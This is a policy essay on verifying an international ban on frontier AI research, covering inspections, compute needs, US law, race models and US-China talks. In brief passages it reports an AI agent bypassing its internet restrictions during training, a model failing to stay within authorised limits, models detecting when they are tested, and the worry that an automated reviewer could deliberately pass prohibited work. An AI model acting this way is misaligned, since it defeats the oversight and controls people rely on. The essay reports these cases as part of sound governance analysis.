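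One sign of the Soviet biological weapons programme came in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Western governments were suspicious, but the Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and outside scientists disagreed for years about whether that was true. Biopreparat's cover held until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. The programme continued after his defection. The British and American governments pressed Soviet leaders privately, and visitors to several sites in 1991 met with evasion. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

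If 30,000 people worked on the programme for 15 years before one senior insider exposed it, that is one decisive report in 450,000 person-years, a rate several thousand times lower than the 1 per cent in the earlier calculation. The comparison is rough, because the workforce grew over time and some émigrés had given less detailed accounts earlier. The Soviet state also made it extremely difficult to leave the country or talk to foreigners. Still, the case shows that a repressive government can keep a very large project going for years, and that the project may continue for some time after being exposed.

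The Biological Weapons Convention had almost none of the methods Scher proposes, so its failure does not show that they would fail. Article IX would at least give foreign officials the right to interview scientists, which nobody had in the Soviet Union of the 1970s. But biological weapons needed factories, animals and test sites, and an AI research project would be much easier to hide.

### Challenge inspections

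The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has far stronger rules. Inspectors regularly visit declared plants, where they may interview staff and see records. A member state that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in that country at short notice. The suspected government cannot refuse, and the treaty organisation's council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. Scher takes this as a model for international search warrants, which a judge might approve after the host country had consented to the judge's appointment.

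No country has demanded a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria joined in 2013, and investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons later concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons after joining, but members relied on special missions and negotiations instead. A government that demands an inspection and finds nothing embarrasses itself and invites a demand in return. The right to inspect may still deter some cheating, since a government could use it at any time. But it has produced no evidence about any suspected site, and governments might be just as reluctant to use it for AI. MIRI's draft would also require both the United States and China to agree to a surprise inspection.

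Evidence of AI research could be removed faster than evidence of chemical weapons. A government has up to 108 hours after chemical weapons inspectors reach the country to let them into the site, and chemicals can leave traces in soil and on equipment for longer than that. An AI laboratory could copy its code to a small drive and wipe its computers within an hour.

### Inside declared laboratories

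Governments could inspect the work itself at companies that accept inspection. Scher ranks automated code review highest among the methods. An AI system would read the company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and would report only whether it had found prohibited work. Inspectors could learn that a program contained a new training algorithm without seeing the algorithm. The system would have to apply the treaty's definition of restricted research, so the difficulties of that definition would also affect the review.

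Human reviewers could not check all the code alone. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as its AI model Claude produces more of the code. If review is automated, inspectors need proof that every piece of code went through it, including whatever an engineer wrote at home. They also need to know that nobody can trick the reviewing system into approving prohibited work, and that the system would not deliberately let such work through. Relying on the system in this way is awkward for supporters of a ban, who want one partly because they do not trust AI systems that capable.

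Other methods would catch mistakes or make lying riskier. The American nuclear regulator has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and auditors could similarly work inside AI companies. Companies might also have to register research plans before starting work. If inspectors later found unregistered research, the company could hardly claim that it had misunderstood the rules. Five or more employees from different departments might regularly sign statements that no prohibited research was going on, much as American chief executives must certify their companies' accounts. These statements would cost very little, but they would not stop a group of employees who were good at lying together.

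Inspectors could also test a company's models. If the company's training budget stays the same and its research is legal, a new model should not be much better than the last one, so a sudden improvement would be a reason to investigate. However, nobody can predict accurately how good a model should be, and some models can now detect when they are being tested, so the results could not prove a violation.

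### How much computing research needs

Testing a new method on monitored chips might reveal the research to inspectors, so it matters how many chips a research project needs. Barnett (2025) measured this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* for 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He focused on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. For each innovation, he found the original paper, added up the compute used in all its reported experiments, and noted how much hardware the researchers had.

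Many of the totals are tiny by today's standards. The last column of the table shows how long one H100 would take to reach four of them at 40 per cent of its top speed.

| Innovation | Compute in the original experiments | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 6 hours |
| The transformer | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 28 hours |
| RMSNorm, which keeps the numbers inside a network stable | 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 4 days |
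| FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of a transformer | 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 18 days |

Barnett found that researchers could have made about half of the 36 discoveries with no more than eight H100s. A limit on total compute at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019, would also have allowed about half. MIRI's draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites, so researchers could repeat many of these discoveries without hiding any chips. Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, presents his result as a reason not to rely on compute limits alone. It is also a reason to doubt that inspectors could enforce the research limits that the draft adds.

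The real totals were higher, because published papers leave out failed experiments and follow-up work often tests an idea on a much larger scale. But a group in hiding would try to use less computation than these researchers, who had no reason to economise. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no calculation, but some of these needed many chips at once. Testing ZeRO, a technique for dividing a model among many chips, took the speed of about 50 H100s. Barnett also left out later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, and innovations that companies kept secret.

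Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the total compute used to develop each one grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues until 2028, a typical innovation will take about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that MIRI's draft would allow for a training run. But companies could buy as many chips as they could afford during the period studied, so there is little reason to expect people evading a ban to follow the same trend.

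In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT present experimental evidence that some improvements help mainly in large training runs. They trained small transformers and small LSTMs, an older type of network, and measured how much compute each needed to reach a given quality. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If the trend continues beyond the sizes they tested, an early transformer would have had about a 350-fold advantage at a compute budget typical of 2023.

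The MIT group found another gain of this kind in the work of DeepMind researchers, who in 2022 discovered a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Together the two changes account for 88 per cent, on a logarithmic scale, of the progress up to 2023 that the group could reconstruct. Most of the smaller improvements the group tested gave less than a twofold gain, and the gain was about the same at every size.

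This is more encouraging for inspectors, because a researcher with a few chips may see only a small part of an important method's benefit and abandon it. Gains in small experiments also often disappear at larger scale, so anyone who wanted to be sure a method worked would need a larger experiment, which would be easier to discover. But the MIT group's largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, so the 350-fold figure is a long extrapolation, and a small error in the measured trend would change it considerably.

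The transformer, which appears in both studies, helps reconcile them. It is the largest single source of progress in the MIT group's account, and its benefits grew enormously with scale. Yet it already beat competing models when its inventors tested it on eight chips much slower than H100s. People can therefore discover a method in private but need a great many chips to get its full benefit. Inspectors are unlikely to catch the discovery but have a better chance of detecting the method once it is in use.

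Restrictions might change which methods people find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have produced methods that favour large scale because they expected more compute every year. Under a ban, they would have a reason to look for methods that help small models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) offers DeepSeek-V3 as an example of progress with limited hardware. Its final training took 2.8 million chip-hours, while a Llama model that performed no better took 31 million on better chips. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. Even 2.8 million chip-hours would take sixteen chips 20 years, so this example does not show that a private cluster could produce a frontier model.

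### Checking training runs for unknown methods

Scher relies on the gap between discovering a method and benefiting from it. Suppose a covert group finds a better training algorithm on a small hidden cluster. It would want to use a large data centre to build a powerful model, but inspectors there would check its code against the methods known when the ban began, much as they would use the draft's list of approved methods. An unfamiliar method relevant to advanced AI would suggest that somebody had done prohibited research, and the inspectors could stop the run before the group benefited from the method, without having to find the people who invented it.

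The check works only if hidden clusters are too small to train a dangerous model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a site must be to escape outside notice. Satellites can usually recognise a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents by its large cooling plant. At 1,000, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hotel or supermarket, and 100 would fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside. The figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis, and the paper does not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner deliberately disguises them.

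A cluster of that size could carry out both a forbidden training run and the research for it without using a monitored site. The check is therefore strongest against groups with hundreds of chips or fewer, and weakest against governments. It would also have trouble detecting improvements in training data, because a carefully improved set of examples looks much like any other, whereas a new algorithm is visible in the code. Scher suggests limiting the share of training examples that AI systems produce, but researchers have not finished the tools that would prove which data a model learned from.

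### When AI systems do the research

Most methods for finding covert projects rely on people, who can get frightened, change their minds, be tempted by a reward or tell a friend. Automating AI research would remove many of those people. If AI systems took over the work of 45 people in a project of 50, only five would be left to report it, and the yearly chance of a report in the earlier example would fall from about 40 per cent to about 5 per cent. Interviews, employment records and sting operations would also lose much of their value. Scher writes that covert research now needs both experts and compute, but may later need only compute.

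The latest figures come from Anthropic, which in September 2026 published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a six-level scale designed by the research group Epoch AI, from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works without any human involvement. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude worked at level 4 for 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. At that level, which Anthropic describes as AI that "leads", Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. For more than 90 per cent of the work, it did at least large parts of the task under close direction. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

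The index is limited to one company, which published the figures about itself. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks. Leading a quarter of the work is also different from producing a quarter of the progress, because people may keep the most important work, such as deciding which experiments to run. Public tests point in the same direction. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results when given its code and data, which is much easier than thinking of a new result. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test 15 months later.

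A covert project that used AI systems as researchers would need chips to run them, which could make it easier to find, but it might not need many. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token it writes. An H100 running at a tenth of its top speed could produce about 500 tokens a second, enough for ten AI systems writing 50 tokens a second each. Sixteen chips could run about 160 such systems, with no computing power left for experiments. It is uncertain whether a model of that size could do useful research, but this would become more likely as models improved.

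A treaty could try to restrict access to suitable models. Scher suggests, for example, limiting computer code to 5 per cent of a new model's training data and requiring the model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. But nobody can yet prove that a model lacks an ability, since someone may later find a way to bring it out. Governments could not recall models already downloaded, and Scher doubts that companies could protect their secret models against a determined state.

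Automation could make verification easier inside declared organisations, because companies already keep detailed records of their AI systems' reasoning and output, while an employer that recorded everything its staff thought and typed would face strong objections. According to Raj, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents running on its main internal platform at any time in August, and a monitoring program checked all their actions before they took effect. The program blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 records a week, and people reviewed roughly 50 of the most serious. Inspectors could use similar programs to search for prohibited research. But proving to a foreign government that the monitoring covered every chip would be harder than building the program, and users might disguise their requests.

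Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially if AI systems become good at research before governments agree on a ban. He is uncertain how easily countries could verify restrictions. Automating research most weakens the methods that governments could use soonest, such as whistleblowers and interviews. Technical checks on chips would hold up better, but they are not ready yet.

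### The costs to privacy, science and political freedom

Scher warns that bad actors could use these methods for political repression, to suppress legitimate research or extend surveillance. The risk varies by method. Rewarding whistleblowers intrudes on hardly anyone, while monitoring software on researchers' computers or phone-free secure offices would affect thousands of people who had broken no rule. A government could also accuse an inconvenient scientist of prohibited research and keep the evidence secret on the grounds that it was dangerous. Requiring an international judge's approval would offer some protection, provided the judge could see the evidence.

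Reviewing research before publication would cost science some of its openness. Computer scientists often work in public, sharing code before they have finished a project, and they could no longer do so in the areas under review. Scher hopes that software could make such reviews quick. That would shorten the delay, but other researchers still could not build on or correct work that the reviewers held back.

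Inspection can also spread the knowledge it is meant to contain. An auditor must understand a dangerous new algorithm to recognise it, and under Article IX the auditors would come from the United States and China. Each country would send trained observers into the other's best laboratories. Automated review that reports only violations would reduce this problem, if both governments trusted the software.

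The least intrusive methods also work better in the United States than in China. An American researcher who reports a secret project can talk to journalists, hire a lawyer and leave the country, while a Chinese researcher who reports one risks far more. The United States might therefore expect its own violations to be exposed and China's to stay hidden. More intrusive inspections in both countries would narrow that gap, but they would give the Chinese state new reasons to watch its scientists and would subject American scientists to some of the same surveillance.

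## Would governments adopt such restrictions and keep to them?

Inspectors can only verify compliance with rules that governments have accepted. In the United States, Congress would have to pass the restrictions and the courts would have to uphold them. After that, every government in the agreement would need to expect to gain more by keeping to it than by cheating.

### What the First Amendment allows

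*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines two policies, licensing AI models and classifying AI research as secret. Mark did most of the work, and MIRI presents the paper as a starting point for further analysis. Scher also co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the legal obstacles.

Courts have not settled which parts of AI the First Amendment protects as speech. Mark and Scher rely on a 1999 ruling about Snuffle, an encryption program that Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish. The judges protected its source code because programmers use such code to explain ideas to each other, but they did not extend this protection to object code, which only machines read. By analogy, a model's parameters probably get little protection, since people don't use them to express ideas to each other. Training algorithms probably get more, because people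 write, discuss and teach them. The ruling is weak authority, since the court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. But if other courts follow its reasoning, training algorithms, which limits on chips cannot control, will have the strongest constitutional protection of any part of AI.

Classifying research would cause the most serious problem, because courts presume that prior restraints, which are government orders that forbid publication in advance, are unlawful. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under the test from that case, the government must show that publication "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Mark and Scher doubt that a forecast of extinction would meet this test without hard evidence, so they advise against blanket research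 bans. They wrote before the Hugging Face attack, but that incident would not help the government much, because it does not show that publishing a training method leads to disaster. MIRI's draft would forbid people to publish or teach prohibited research, so a broad reading of it comes close to the kind of blanket ban that Mark and Scher advise against.

Licensing is easier to defend. A licence is also a prior restraint, but courts accept one if the law sets clear standards, the agency decides promptly, a judge can review the decision and the government has to justify a refusal. If the safety tests measure what a model does, regardless of the views it expresses, the government only has to show that they serve an important interest. If the tests screen for particular content, such as instructions for making a biological weapon, the government must prove that its interest is compelling and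 that the rule is narrowly tailored to it.

The government has sometimes met that stricter standard. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups in conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack. Mark and Scher infer that judges might accept rules against AI-assisted biological weapons. They think some judges would find loss of control over AI too abstract, though it is the danger that most worries supporters of a ban.

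Others think the Constitution protects much more of AI. In TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment*, the organisation's lawyer Corbin Barthold argues that the public has a right to receive whatever AI models write. Courts have barely begun to consider this. According to TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), one federal judge refused to dismiss, on First Amendment grounds, a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.ai, but the case later settled. R Street's *AI, free speech, and America’s real advantage over China* reports that xAI has sued Colorado, claiming that the state's AI law unconstitutionally pressures developers to change how they train models. If xAI wins on that argument, the ruling could threaten rules on training models as well as rules on their outputs.

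### Born secret and the hydrogen bomb article

The Atomic Energy Act is the closest American precedent for classifying research. It makes information about nuclear weapons "born secret", even when a private scientist works it out alone. A 1954 revision let industry use some of the information for civilian power and relaxed the standard for releasing more. Sharing what remains secret is a crime if the person means to injure the United States or give another country an advantage. Prosecutors rarely bring such cases, partly because a public trial might reveal more secrets.

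Only one court has directly considered the doctrine. In 1979 The Progressive, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had pieced together from public sources. The government asked Judge Robert Warren to stop it. He issued a temporary order against publication on 9 March (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979) and replaced it with an injunction later that month. He accepted that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but wrote that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all" (quoted by Middle Tennessee State University).

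The injunction kept the article out of print for about six months. In September a small newspaper, the Madison Press Connection, published a California computer programmer's letter on the same subject. The Justice Department gave up the next day, according to The Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts to Suppress*. The Progressive printed Morland's article in November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*.

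The government dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional or whether officials may silence someone who used only public sources. Warren's ruling does not bind other courts, and even if it did, it might not help an AI regulator. The ruling concerned a weapon whose destructive power was well known, and no clear precedent allows a prior restraint because of a speculative danger, even one of extinction.

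The case also suggests that such restrictions would be hard to enforce. One small newspaper was enough to defeat the injunction, and a training algorithm would be easier to circulate now than Morland's article was in 1979. Morland's readers still needed plutonium and a large factory to build a bomb, whereas someone who obtained a secret algorithm might need only chips they already owned.

### Agencies, licences and treaties

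A president could not safely rely on existing law to license AI models. Under the "major questions" doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. In 2024 the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of their own powers. Mark and Scher conclude that no agency currently has authority to license frontier models or classify AI research. The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act for its AI rules, but they consider it too risky a substitute because it is meant to secure supplies for national defence, not to restrict them.

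An agency with the right powers might still be slow. A major regulation can spend 90 days in White House review, 30 to 180 days open to public comment and another 90 days in a final review. Together these steps can take 210 to 360 days, not counting the time to write the rule or answer the comments. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by roughly half to two thirds in that time. Questionnaires for ten or more companies need a separate approval, which Mark and Scher say can take up to 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268.

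They want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from most of these procedures. This would let it keep up with the technology, but public comment is how an agency learns that a definition is too broad. Such a warning might have helped the tuberculosis researchers who lost their grants under the order on gain-of-function research. The regulator would still need evidence for its definitions, because courts strike down rules they find arbitrary.

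The Fourteenth Amendment requires the states to respect due process and equal protection, and the Fifth Amendment imposes similar duties on the federal government. Neither gives anyone a right to develop new technology, but once a company holds a licence, the government generally cannot take it away without notice and a hearing. In 1971 the Supreme Court stopped Georgia from suspending the licences of uninsured drivers after accidents without first considering whether they might have been at fault. Officials can act before a hearing in an emergency, as when they seize diseased food, so a regulator could probably do the same to suspend an immediately dangerous model.

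Mark and Scher suggest that licences should expire, so that developers do not acquire a permanent entitlement. They also warn regulators not to single out one company without a documented reason. They do not address whether the government would owe compensation for a model that it kept off the market. A ban would raise that question on a much larger scale, because it would affect research programmes and data centres worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

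A treaty would not remove these limits, because the Supreme Court held in 1957 that an international agreement cannot override constitutional rights. A treaty also needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which in 1999 rejected a ban on nuclear tests that President Clinton had been the first leader to sign. Bans on publishing and teaching would be the hardest rules in MIRI's draft to defend. Limits on chips and training runs would probably be the easiest, because they mainly restrict what people do with machines.

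### The race to the precipice

Legal permission to restrict AI research would be useless if governments preferred to race to build AI. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman explained in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) why developers might neglect safety even though none of them wants a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) built on their model.

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum *μ*.
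2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. This is the probability that no disaster happens if that team wins.
3. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the AI.
4. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

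Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way would be worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. The second team therefore stays behind as long as

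*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*) × *s*, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader picks the highest safety level at which it still wins, which is its lead divided by the enmity (Δ/*e*), or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity. With full enmity and a lead of 0.4, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity cuts the risk to 20 per cent.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also considered teams that know only their own capability and teams that know no team's capability, not even their own. Their formulas give the following average risks of disaster for *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2.

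| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous because the leader's margin is likely to be smaller. More information also increases the risk, which surprised the modellers. A team that knows the race is close has a stronger reason to cut corners than one that cannot tell whether doing so would make the difference. However, if enmity between teams is weak and each knows only its own capability, a third team can make the race safer because the winner is then likely to be more capable.

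The result about information suggests that governments in a race may become less careful if they exchange information about their capabilities without limiting anything. Inspectors who verify a binding limit also show each government how close its rival is, but that knowledge does little harm if the limit holds. The model cannot show whether a treaty would work, though, because it treats building AI as a single decision for each team and gives teams no way to agree to wait.

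Later studies differ on whether a large enough danger would make countries hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that they may race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. The clearest case is a government that is sure its rival will build the technology anyway. It faces the danger whether or not it races, so only the advantage of being first affects its choice.

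The case for racing fails if racing itself makes a disaster more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that it does, because speed leaves less time for caution and one country's racing encourages its opponents to race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. A government that accepts these arguments would prefer mutual restraint to winning a dangerous race, but it would still want to know that its rival was holding back too.

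### When cheating pays

A simple condition shows how much verification such a government would need. Let *d* be the probability that inspectors detect a violation, *L* what the cheating state loses if they do, and *G* what it gains if they don't. The state complies if

*d* × *L* > (1 − *d*) × *G*, which means *d* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

If a government would gain as much from cheating undetected as it would lose from being caught, any detection rate above 50 per cent is enough to deter it. The rate must exceed 90 per cent if the gain is nine times the loss, and 99 per cent if it is 99 times the loss. Supporters of a ban expect superintelligence to bring its owner enormous power if it works, which raises the required rate.

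Inspectors are more likely to find a covert project the longer it runs. If they have a 37 per cent chance of finding it each year, they have about a 90 per cent chance of finding it within five years, since 1 − 0.63⁵ ≈ 0.90. This helps against a project that needs five years, but not against one that can finish within a year.

The second reason to comply is fear of the technology. Suppose a state values success at nine times the penalty for getting caught, but a covert project has a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster that the state considers 50 times as bad as the penalty. The project's expected gain if undetected falls to 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 50 = 3.1 times the penalty, and a 76 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the state considers the disaster 100 times as bad as the penalty, it expects to lose by cheating even if there is no chance of detection. A government that considers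 the danger imaginary will need very close monitoring, so persuading governments that the danger is real may do as much for compliance as better inspections.

The condition treats the loss from being caught as fixed, but no court can punish the United States or China. The main penalty for either would be that the other resumed the race. That hurts only if the other country finds out early enough to catch up, so inspectors should aim to detect cheating quickly as well as reliably.

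Detecting a violation may not restore compliance either. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty prohibited. Russia denied it, and five years later the United States withdrew and the treaty ended. Both countries had complied for about two decades before the alleged tests, and they had destroyed the missiles the treaty covered. Still, a few years of undetected or unpunished cheating on AI restrictions might decide a race to superintelligence, whereas a few extra missiles did not decide the balance of power in Europe.

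### Would restraint give China the lead?

McGinnis claimed that restraint would empower the worst states, and people who make this argument now usually mean China. The Institute for Progress estimates that American models are about eight months ahead of Chinese ones, and Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would need around six months to catch up if the United States stopped.

With a lead of eight months, the United States could stop for about eight months, or work at half speed for about sixteen, before China drew level, provided that Chinese developers kept up their present pace. A two-week pause would use up about 6 per cent of the lead. A unilateral halt of twenty years, the length that supporters of a ban want, would exceed the lead many times over.

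This calculation probably exaggerates how fast China would catch up, because Chinese developers learn from American models and publications and would have less to copy during an American pause. But a lead in automated AI research might grow quickly, which would make eight months a bigger advantage than it sounds. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House security official, said the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A country that believes this has less reason to accept a treaty that would keep it behind.

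In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri argues that the AI race does not justify deregulation. He disputes three promises he sees behind that policy: that deregulation will create a lasting lead, speed up innovation and make the country safer. He argues that leads do not last, since the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, and that clear rules often help investment. He also argues that a race without safeguards would spread tools for information warfare and biological weapons to everyone and, in the long run, put systems into use that nobody could control.

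The evidence on the gap is less decisive than it looks. A 2 per cent difference in test scores does not show how many months behind the weaker model is, and later estimates still put the lead at six to eight months. If leads vanish within months, sacrificing safety for one makes little sense, but a country that holds back alone will also lose its lead within months.

Abiri's second reply makes a stronger case for moderate regulation, such as audits, liability and incident reporting, than for a ban. Much of the research he cites concerns environmental rules under which companies went on making cars and electricity, so it provides little evidence about a law forbidding companies to train larger models at all. Supporters of either approach could still agree with his conclusion that the only way to win is not to play.

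The warning about China is right if only one country restrains its AI research for a long time. It is a much weaker objection to an agreement that binds both China and the United States, unless China could cheat more successfully.

### What companies did in 2026

Some companies have already paused parts of their work. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models close to release and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

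On 20 September an OpenAI agent bypassed its internet restrictions during training. OpenAI then announced a broader pause in training and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The company said it would resume training only when confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests.

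These pauses show that a leading company can interrupt valuable work at short notice, even in a race. But the August pauses were short and covered only part of the companies' work, and each company decided for itself when it was safe enough to resume. They also followed failures that might have happened again within days, whereas a treaty would require companies to stop for years because of a danger that had not yet appeared.

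Anthropic had earlier weakened a promise of this longer kind. Its policy had committed it to pausing development if it could not make its models adequately safe. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the version that took effect in February 2026 dropped this commitment, and that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. The race model predicts similar behaviour, because the leading team's safety in it depends on the size of its lead. This is also a reason to doubt voluntary promises, since companies are most tempted to abandon them when the race is close. Anthropic's chief executive now wants governments to impose common rules, which would remove that temptation if they covered every serious competitor.

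### The American government's position

The US government has said repeatedly that it does not want to slow AI down. In a 2025 speech in Paris that Abiri quotes, Vice President Vance said that too many rules could destroy the AI industry just as it was starting to grow. That May, the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the ban did not become law. An executive order later that year called for American dominance in AI under a "minimally burdensome" national framework and directed officials to challenge onerous state laws, according to JD Supra's *AI Legal Watch* (2025).

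The incidents of 2026 changed this position only a little. On 29 September, the day he signed the voluntary White House accord, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026) reports that before his summit with President Xi he opposed new rules that might slow development, but said the authorities could step in if necessary. That leaves room for an emergency measure against one company but hardly any for the permanent ban in the Sanders bill, which would need either Trump's signature or two-thirds majorities in both houses of Congress to override his veto.

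### The dialogue with China

Trump and Xi met in Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026 and agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of advanced AI. The talks would take place by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments also promised a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House named the talks after "super intelligence", Trump's preferred word for AI. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

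The announcement of a US-Chinese communication channel for AI incidents left out most of the details needed to run it. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), it omitted the starting date, which incidents would qualify and what information each country would share. Arab48 adds that it did not name the agencies in charge. Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had mentioned uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups as possible subjects.

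Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and would probably need technical staff to handle the reports. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and said that anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

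In November Bessent announced that the dialogue had begun. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported him as saying that the two countries were setting up the warning channel and expected to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them. None of these measures limits training, chips or research. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

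The channel could still make a later agreement easier. Domestic reporting rules would give each government better information about its own companies, and technical staff on both sides would learn to work together. Sharing warnings about incidents is less risky than comparing capabilities, because a country can report that an agent escaped without revealing how far ahead its best model is. But a government might hesitate to report an accident that exposed a weakness, and Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well both sides protect sensitive information.

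### How to enforce a deal

Proposals for an agreement with China differ in their first step. MIRI's draft starts with limits on both countries, Amodei with standards among democracies, and the Institute for Progress with verification tools and tighter chip controls.

Each tool for enforcing such a deal changes one part of the compliance condition.

| Tool | What it changes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
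| Inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence | Raises the chance of detection | Small research groups are hard to find |
| Controls on chip exports | Lowers the gain, because a cheat has less compute | China can make more of its own chips |
| Trade and financial sanctions | Raises the loss | They also hurt the countries that impose them |
| Sabotage or military attack | Raises the loss and can end the project | A mistake could start a war |
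| Sharing the benefits of AI | Lowers the gain from winning | A winner might break the promise |

Export controls can make an agreement harder to negotiate, because a country that expects to fall further behind may refuse to sign. The United States could use them as an incentive by selling China more chips for sites that accept inspection. China would then lose later deliveries, repairs and spare parts if it expelled the inspectors. But the sales would also leave China with more computing power if the agreement collapsed.

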